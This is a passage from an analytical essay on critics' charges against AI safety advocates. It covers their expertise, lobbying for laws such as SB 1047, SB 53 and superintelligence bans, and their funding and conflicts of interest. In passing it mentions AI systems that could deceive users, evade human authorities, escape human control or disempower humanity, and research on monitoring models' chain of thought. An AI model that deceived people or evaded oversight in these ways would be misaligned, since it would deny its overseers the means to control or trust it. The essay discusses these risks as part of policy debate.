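The founders' defence rests on a similar guess about what would have happened otherwise. Alexander explains that people in AI policy feared a race in which every company skimped on safety, and hoped that a careful team would take a clear lead instead. If campaigners shamed the companies most responsive to criticism, those companies might slow down and lose their lead to others that cared less. But he admits that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying it was avoiding a race, because its creation probably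 started one with DeepMind.

Landau-Taylor's charge and the claim that advocates cannot build AI can both be true of the same person. Eliezer Yudkowsky could inspire founders and introduce them to investors without being able to train a model himself. But Landau-Taylor also says that the movement recruited, and sometimes trained, a substantial fraction of the top researchers at the leading companies. If he is right, the movement as a whole has the skill.

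### Advocates who have never trained a large model

The premise fits MIRI much better. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, then came to believe that such a machine would be catastrophic unless somebody first worked out how to control it. He is self-taught and has no university degree. Soares worked as a software engineer at Google, which is not the same as training frontier models. For most of its history the institute did mathematical research on idealised reasoners, including how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. MIRI has never trained a large language model, and it now works mainly on public communication and policy.

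As organisations, PauseAI and ControlAI lack both the skill and the money to build a frontier model, although some of their supporters may have technical jobs.

These groups would also refuse to build superintelligence if they could, since they want nobody to build it. A critic can fairly reply that it is easy to refuse to do something you could never have done. That reply doesn't work against people who gave up jobs at the leading companies. Their refusal, like Coxon's, is not a sign of ignorance. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, and Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and started an organisation that warns about AI.

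### Whether a judge of risk has to be a builder

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as designing an experiment or training a model. Interactional expertise is understanding the field well enough to discuss it with its practitioners and judge their arguments, without being able to do the work. People acquire it by talking to practitioners for years.

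Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades but had never done their research. He and a gravitational-wave physicist wrote answers to the same questions about the subject, and nine other specialists tried to tell which of the two was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins. The test was small and covered only what a person can put into words, but it suggests that someone can learn to reason like a specialist without working in the field.

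Collins and Evans argue that outsiders can't acquire interactional expertise by reading alone, because someone who knows only the published papers can't easily tell which ones specialists take seriously and which they have forgotten. A campaigner who learned about AI from books and podcasts may have this weakness. MIRI's leading figures are less likely to, because they have argued with company researchers for many years. In 2013, for instance, Amodei took part in a long debate on strategy with Yudkowsky. Alexander compares the closeness between AI companies and their worried critics to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties. This closeness makes their opinions less independent, but it is also how outsiders acquire interactional expertise.

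Governments rely on people who did not make a dangerous product to judge its risks. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. She had not developed the drug, but she kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Kelsey was a physician with a doctorate in pharmacology, so her case shows only that people with relevant training can judge a product's risks without having made it.

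The Federal Aviation Administration does not build airliners, and it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it did not tell the officials responsible for pilot training that it had widened the conditions under which an automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down. That system contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The regulator's problem was that it relied on Boeing for information that Boeing did not provide, not that it had never built an airliner.

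Even outsiders who know the field well may not know what the newest AI model does, because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that high costs stop independent researchers from repeating the companies' work to check it. This is a reason to give qualified outsiders more access, and some outside evaluators have already found weaknesses in companies' safety claims.

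The comparison with drugs and aircraft is limited, though, because much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Kelsey could ask for studies of an existing pill, and engineers can load a wing until it snaps, but neither outsiders nor builders can directly test future AI systems.

### How outsiders and builders go wrong

Outsiders may misjudge what is feasible. Someone who has never trained a model may imagine that a system can improve itself overnight, when each improvement might take months of computing and tedious debugging. Landau-Taylor complains that advocates' forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive rest on the intuitions of technologists who agree with them. An outsider can just as easily underestimate the technology, for example by assuming in 2020 that larger language models would soon stop improving, despite the evidence Kaplan and colleagues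 published that year.

People who build AI know more than others about how training works, but they also talk about questions this knowledge doesn't answer. Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast how well a model will predict text, but not which abilities it will gain as it improves or what people will do with them. The chance that a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon depends on biology and policing as well as machine learning.

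Builders may also overrate their own creation. An essay in Prospect blames a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions most people cannot comprehend, and argues that people in the industry have come to believe it. On this view, they find AI terrifying partly because they are impressed by their own genius. The essay cites the precedent of the 1950s, when some of the field's founders expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. Even a computer that could beat the world chess champion took until 1997. Hinton's work on neural networks doesn't make him an authority on consciousness, and the essay notes that very few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious.

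But pride could also make a builder play down the danger, since few people like to think their life's work will do harm. The ability to build AI doesn't settle the matter either, because the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree. Hinton and Bengio consider the danger grave, while LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, says he isn't worried.

### Coxon's tenure and the meaning of "expert"

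Coxon's resignation turned this general problem into an argument about his own qualifications. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the technology journalist Karl Bode stresses that Coxon had spent "all of four months" at Anthropic. Bode describes AI researchers as "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" and says that those predicting extinction lack the experience, wisdom and credentials to do so. Prospect calls Coxon a junior researcher.

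The four-month figure is correct, but it leaves out most of Jacob Coxon's three years in the industry. He spent them on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Reports describe him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models. He moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. He was new to safety research but had experience building AI, so the claim that advocates cannot build the technology is false of him.

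How much Coxon's experience counts depends on the claim. He is a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, since even a junior employee can know what his colleagues say. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and added that the company did not yet have a plan. Coxon's experience gives less support to his prediction that AI could kill everyone. Three years of pretraining work helps him judge how fast models are improving, but helps much less in judging whether governments could contain a dangerous one.

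Bode makes a fair point that AI researchers are not sociologists, anthropologists or historians. His main argument against the warnings is weaker. He objects that software has not gained human-level awareness, but a system could be dangerous without being aware. The fear Coxon described to CBS News was of an intelligence "smart enough to kill us".

Bender complains that journalists treat the people who build AI as the experts on it. That complaint is hard to combine with the accusation that safety advocates deserve no hearing because they cannot build it. A critic who used both arguments would dismiss Coxon for having trained several models while also dismissing Yudkowsky for never having trained one.

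Collins and Evans's work partly supports Bender. They discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose land was contaminated by fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists understood radioactivity but ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep graze on the fells, so some of the scientists' advice was useless. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they were contributory experts on sheep. Teachers, nurses and computer security staff may likewise know things about the effects of AI that its developers do not. That is a good reason to consult more people about AI, but it doesn't make the developers' knowledge of their own models less useful.

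## What regulatory influence they have sought and gained

It is true that most independent AI safety groups seek influence through regulation, and they do so openly. PauseAI and ControlAI exist to change the law, and the Center for AI Safety has a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Investors who lobby on the other side also seek influence through regulation. How much this counts against the safety groups depends on how much influence they have gained and who would hold the powers they ask for. Advocates seek less power for themselves if they want the attorney general to enforce a rule than if they want to enforce it themselves.

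### The pause letter and SB 1047

No leading developer stopped training its strongest models after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback. The letter's requests for new government regulators and a system of outside audits had more success.

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help a legislator write and promote it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. His office named the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice, a youth group. The sponsors did not all have the same concerns. The director of Economic Security Action California backed the bill as a way to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power".

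The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests for the most serious dangers. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

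The developer would not have needed a licence. It would have judged for itself whether a model met this standard, but the attorney general could have read its safety plan and sued if the developer broke the law. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

The final version of the bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, mainly to approve regulations written by an existing state agency, such as updates to the definition of the models covered. State politicians would have appointed the board's members, with one seat for an expert in AI safety and others for the AI industry and open-source developers. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls the bill a failed attempt at "a sweeping new regulatory agency", which exaggerates what the final version contained and better fits an earlier draft. According to a California Assembly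 analysis, that draft had a Division of Frontier Models to oversee the developers' risk assessments and audits.

Nathan Calvin, who worked on policy for the Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. His examples were hackers taking down critical infrastructure and AI models helping to design biological weapons.

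Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Silicon Valley had opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), but Newsom gave a reason that a safety advocate could have given. He objected in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

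### The state laws that passed

Newsom also convened a working group of AI experts. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put their recommendations into law, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored this bill too. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Under the text the California Legislature considered, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general enforces the law.

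Legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents before passing it. According to the California Assembly's account, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to issue certain regulations. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Companies still write their own safety rules under it, and the state can penalise them for failing to publish or follow them.

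New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored, follows a similar pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, that they will have 72 hours to report critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and that a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The act gives the power to supervise developers to the state, including a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

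Illinois revived the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law therefore gives some power to auditors as well as to the state.

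Safety groups have influence in state capitals, but they have gained much less than they first asked for. The sponsors of SB 1047 wanted a legal duty not to release a dangerous model, whereas California and New York mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

### Bans on superintelligence

The campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence ask for far more power and have so far gained almost none. ControlAI wrote its own bill for the United Kingdom with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban systems capable of overriding or evading the human authorities responsible for national security, restrict work that leads towards such systems, and create new criminal offences. It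 would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

The campaign group ControlAI openly drafted Sobel's UK bill to ban superintelligent AI. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the group's authorship the day before Sobel introduced the bill. MLex also notes that private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

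U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. In March, Sanders had introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. He and Casar said the new bill would hold AI companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) quotes past statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards.

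*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first definition might already cover the best models on the market. Building such a system would carry up to 20 years in prison, and a company that tried would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

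A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban anyone from building a superintelligence, so nobody could lawfully control one, but it would give a new cabinet department a great deal of power over other advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to send the department their plans before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until the department had written its rules. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions.

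Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Even some safety advocates think it goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

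MIRI's researchers have proposed a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. It would also require any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. That is only about four times what a typical academic AI researcher could use in 2024. The Dossier calls the plan "complete tyranny over the AI ecosystem", which is an exaggeration, but the treaty would certainly give a coalition of states led by the US and China power over many people who are nowhere near building a superintelligence. No government has adopted the plan.

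The Dossier also cites a proposal by Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, for an international consortium that would run "the world's only artificial general intelligence project". This comes closest to what critics fear because it would concentrate the technology in one body instead of stopping it, but Miotti wanted governments, not ControlAI, to control that body.

### Whether advocates would become the regulators

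These laws and proposals would give formal authority to attorneys general, government departments or intergovernmental bodies, not to safety groups. Advocates could still gain authority indirectly, by auditing companies, sitting on advisory boards or taking jobs in the new agencies.

Auditing is the most likely route to regulatory influence. A California Assembly analysis of another state bill defines an AI auditor broadly enough to include non-profits and academic institutions. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of those who do learned it in the safety movement. If a law requires audits, some of the work will probably go to people who campaigned for them. Critics raised this problem during the fight over SB 1047, after noticing that Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation was sponsoring the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models.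 He then said he would give up his stake.

The same difficulty exists in other industries. Governments let accountants audit companies even though accountants have opinions about accounting law. The usual remedy is to make auditors disclose their interests and to bar those with close ties to the firms they audit. HotAir's charge that Anthropic's friends would end up auditing Anthropic is a good reason to adopt such rules, rather than to abandon audits and leave the company to assess itself.

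Advisory boards give advocates less power than government jobs do. The department Sanders and Casar propose would have a board of AI experts, some of whom might come from safety groups, but the board could only advise. The evidence about government jobs is better because advocates have been taking them for years.

### Fellows, think tanks and government institutes

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows such arrangements.

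Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, leaders of the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI work. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, because the fellows could help write laws affecting companies with ties to their funder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that the network's message to lawmakers amounted to: "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

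Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said his organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", and that it valued ideological diversity. The senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions, and Young's office said that its fellow did little work on AI.

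Later reporting makes the network look less partisan, though still well connected. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some had worked on export controls for AI chips, which many effective altruists support. Others had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation. The influence can outlast the fellowships, because many fellows get permanent government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, says that every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service.

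The case of RAND, a large, old think tank, is stronger evidence of influence on an actual policy. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in Biden's White House. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI companies to several policy groups, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman explained that the document wasn't final.

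That autumn President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. RAND staff had shaped parts of the order. Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon uncovered their role and discussed it with Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. RAND called its contribution initial recommendations. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in a letter to Matheny that all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate appeared in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Much of the letter alleges a plan to censor Americans, and the AI recommendations provide little evidence for that. The overlap Cruz found is still worth taking seriously because RAND admitted that it had helped.

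Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for Matheny to spend as he chose. He used it for research for policymakers and for training people in technology policy. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a second gift on similar terms in October 2023, the month of the executive order, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another in May 2025. RAND said that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions, but some of its employees were still worried. A funder can discourage criticism without dictating anyone's conclusions. Bordelon told Schreckinger that critics accepted that most supporters of the focus on extinction were sincere, but that the money made it hard to find think-tank experts who would criticise that focus publicly.

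Ben Buchanan, a researcher at a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, also joined Biden's White House, where he helped design limits on exporting AI chips to China. Matheny, the centre's founder, had recruited him. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026) that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

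Advocates also joined the institutes that governments set up to test AI models. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. In 2024 the US government made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. These are influential jobs, but neither the British nor the American institute can stop a company from releasing a model, and both have relied on companies' consent to test their models.

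This record supports Landau-Taylor's claim that advocates gained key positions in government, but it doesn't show that they controlled policy. Zwetsloot and the network's critics agreed that it succeeded partly because Washington had very few staff who understood the technology. Much of what the advocates gained was also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and his administration later rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports and removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

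### Ngo on power and backlash

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo describes the safety community as structurally power-seeking. The description fits these episodes well, since grants, government posts and an unpublished licensing plan are the kinds of behaviour he had in mind. He attributes the pattern partly to urgency and the habit of judging actions by their consequences. He also says that many members expect the rest of the world to act too late and think somebody needs a central plan, and that the community focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and its subject abstract.

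Ngo then argued that anyone who seems to be gathering power meets resistance, whatever their reasons. He had already seen journalists treat AI safety as a conspiracy, critics attack billionaire philanthropy, and a movement form to promote open-source AI. He expected the backlash to grow as AI became more important and drew in people who were much better at winning power struggles. To reduce it, he recommended informing the public and creating safeguards against any concentration of power. He also wanted advocates to care less about whether officials already shared their fears and more about whether those officials were competent. Above all, he warned them against thinking it was their job to *ensure* that AI went well. People who believe this, he argued, try to control others, and when the attempt backfires, they seek still more control.

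The events of September 2026 partly support the prediction of a backlash. The US president called the risks a hoax and spoke of a conspiracy. But he also wanted to beat China and had AI investors around him, so he might have said the same about a safety movement with no money and no allies in government.

A later reviewer of Ngo's post made a similar objection, and thought that his facts were right but that his advice had turned out to be nearly useless. The reviewer's reason was that in the American electoral system, any issue prominent enough to produce laws also becomes polarised, however cooperatively its advocates behave. Another reader, contrary to Ngo, suggested that advocates should get better at winning power struggles, which will not reassure anyone who already distrusts them.

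Ngo worked at OpenAI, and it would suit an AI company if outside safety groups sought less power. But he disclosed his job and said that OpenAI had not reviewed the post. He claims that safety groups seek more power than other advocacy groups do, but he offers no measurements comparing them with groups such as environmentalists or gun-rights campaigners. Safety groups are also not the only ones that use outside fellowships to place staff. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows in Congress.

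### Whether the regulation would keep growing

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that AI regulation would keep expanding even if the people who wrote it wanted it to stay narrow.

Most advocates want to regulate only a few frontier companies, but falling costs could allow many more organisations to build dangerous models. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. As an illustration, if the cost of building a model with some dangerous ability started at $100 million and fell at the same rate, it would be $100,000 after three years. Even at the slowest rate in his range, it would be about $3.7 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. A regulator trying to control that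 ability would have to watch all of them, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips.

Hanson adds that no clear line separates AI from other software, and that agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology doesn't change. He also doubts that a "pause" would be temporary. He sees little sign that researchers are close to much better ways of controlling AI, so regulators who waited for them might wait a very long time.

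One answer is to regulate only the most powerful models at any given time and stop regulating older abilities as they become cheap. Hanson replies that this works only if the rules don't slow the leading developers much. Otherwise, others catch up and the number of regulated organisations grows anyway. He thinks even the lighter version would soon need something close to a world government, because so many countries would be able to build frontier models.

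The laws passed so far don't show this kind of growth. SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted models as they became cheaper to train, and the legislators who wrote SB 53 narrowed it before it passed. But Illinois restored audits within a year of California dropping them, and these laws are too new to test a prediction about decades. Hanson's argument applies much more strongly to MIRI's treaty. If researchers found ways to train a dangerous model on fewer chips, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit or accept that the treaty no longer worked.

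Readers of Hanson's post questioned his pessimism about what a delay could achieve. One expected nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes, which companies could avoid by taking more time to apply the safety methods they already have. On that view, a pause could help without any breakthrough, so it could end sooner. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging regulation. He thinks the key question is how likely powerful AI systems are to escape human control and then work together to get what they want.

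## Who gains or loses money by warning

Many professional AI safety researchers would need new jobs if everybody stopped worrying about AI, so there is some truth in Andreessen's remark that they are "paid to be doomers". In the same a16z essay he says that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, but he doesn't show that anybody pays for panic. Donors pay people to study questions such as whether AI models deceive their users, and a researcher could take the money and report that the models don't. The next grant might then be harder to get, which is a reasonable worry about this research, as it is about research on earthquakes or epidemics.

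National Review's *AI Apocalypticism Is a Thinly Veiled Fund-Raising Pitch* makes a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. The letter called for a pause and for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", and some of its signers do that research, so they stood to gain. But someone who sincerely thought AI was dangerous would also want the government to fund research on making it safe, so the request doesn't distinguish sincere signers from greedy ones. The signer with the most obvious commercial interest was probably Elon Musk, who had just incorporated xAI and could have used the six-month pause to catch up with OpenAI.

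### The main donors

Most of the money for independent work on AI risk comes from a few very rich people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of what Open Philanthropy distributes. The organisation has given away more than $4 billion, mostly for other causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's funding, estimated that it had spent about $336 million on AI safety by mid-2023, 12 per cent of its total at the time. In 2025 it offered another $40 million in one call for technical research proposals.

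The Future of Life Institute became rich almost by accident in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that strangers had sent him. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million. Its earlier donors included Musk, who agreed to give $10 million to AI safety after the institute's first big conference, according to Astral Codex Ten.

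Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the institute and is one of the field's main donors. He reported that his donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024, mostly for work on existential risks.

These are large sums for a small field, though Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety up to 2023 was less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The small number of donors matters more than the total they give. A researcher who loses the confidence of two or three of them may have no other source of funding, which could discourage people from publishing reassuring results even if no donor asks for alarming ones.

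Some of these donors also own shares in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor too, though he has reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and safety groups will probably receive part of it. A group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, but that is not a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI. Max Tegmark, who runs the institute Tallinn co-founded, still signed November's statement accusing Anthropic of a reckless attempt to gain power.

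### Pay

Technical researchers at the better-funded non-profits are paid very well. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has advertised research jobs at roughly $250,000 to $450,000 a year. AI companies pay far more. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Someone who could work at either and cared only about money would choose OpenAI.

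This comparison is a good defence of people like Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI for a non-profit, but a poor defence of campaigners who have never trained a model. An AI company probably wouldn't hire them as researchers, so they aren't turning down $1.5 million a year. They might otherwise work at another charity, and may be no worse off where they are. Critics therefore have a slightly better case that money motivates these campaigners, the same people they say cannot build AI, although campaign groups seldom pay enough to attract anyone who is mainly after money.

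Warning can also bring rewards besides a salary. It has brought some advocates book sales, invitations to speak and the attention of senators. Working on safety can even lead to a job at an AI company. Advocates can gain all of this even if their warnings are true, and someone who values fame more than salary could willingly accept lower pay in exchange.

### Personal and financial ties

Critics often mention that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship early. Its page on the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 said that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and lived in the same house as Dario, who worked at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

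Disclosure let outsiders see the conflict of interest but didn't remove it. Karnofsky helped direct charitable money to a company that employed his future brother-in-law, and his household now has a large interest in Anthropic's success. These ties are a reason to discount his praise of Anthropic. They are less reason to discount his warnings, because he was already arguing publicly in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, that AI could be catastrophic.

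Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and the group began inside Christiano's non-profit. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It received a grant of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors.

The companies don't pay METR, but it depends on them for access. Anthropic agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI piloted the same kind of access, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. An evaluator that a company can shut out has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR nevertheless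 published a report on the Hugging Face attack that badly embarrassed OpenAI and helped start the national alarm of September.

Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was the most direct conflict of interest of the three, because the company might have won some of the auditing work that SB 1047 would have created. In July 2024 he promised to give up his shares, said he would stay on as an unpaid adviser, and challenged the venture capitalists fighting the bill to give up their own stakes in AI. He should have dealt with the conflict before anyone complained, but he made the promise two months before Newsom vetoed the bill, when the shares might still have become very valuable.

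### What people gave up

Some people who warn about AI have lost money by doing so, or risked losing it. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is the most famous case and probably the least costly. He gave up a prestigious job, but he was 75, had already sold a company to Google for $44 million, and said age was among his reasons for leaving.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Astral Codex Ten says his refusal could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the policy after a public outcry and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. So he seems to have kept his, though he didn't know he would when he refused.

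Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic equity because he left after four months and none of it vests until an employee has stayed for six, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Astral Codex Ten says he likely gave up millions of dollars, but this is a guess, since Coxon has not given a figure. He would have had to work there for years to earn most of a normal equity grant. The first instalment is the clearest sacrifice, because he could have had it by staying and keeping quiet for another two months, until around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut.

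He still owns equity in OpenAI, and he has told the public that the company is gambling with their lives. That would be an unlikely way to raise the value of his equity, though a cynic might suppose he meant to do so by making AI look powerful.

An act that costs someone money is evidence of sincerity because a person who was only pretending would usually not accept the loss. The evidence is strongest when the cost is large and certain and the person has little to gain. Coxon's case is good but not perfect evidence, since he also gained something when his resignation reached 100 million people. Staying at a company that pays millions is much weaker evidence of what someone thinks. A researcher might stay because they are confident that AI is safe, because they are terrified but need the money, or because they hope to make the technology safer from inside.

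Sincere people can still be badly wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would begin on 21 May. His sacrifice showed that he was sincere, but it gave other New Yorkers no reason to expect the end of the world, because he had no special information about it. Coxon did have inside information, and his sacrifice makes it less likely that he lied about what he saw and heard at work.

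### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their case is harder to interpret than Coxon's because they did not choose to leave. All three had been pressing the company to take more precautions. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and wanted companies to agree not to build models in which this working is hidden from people. Wang had signed the July statement on slowing automated AI research.

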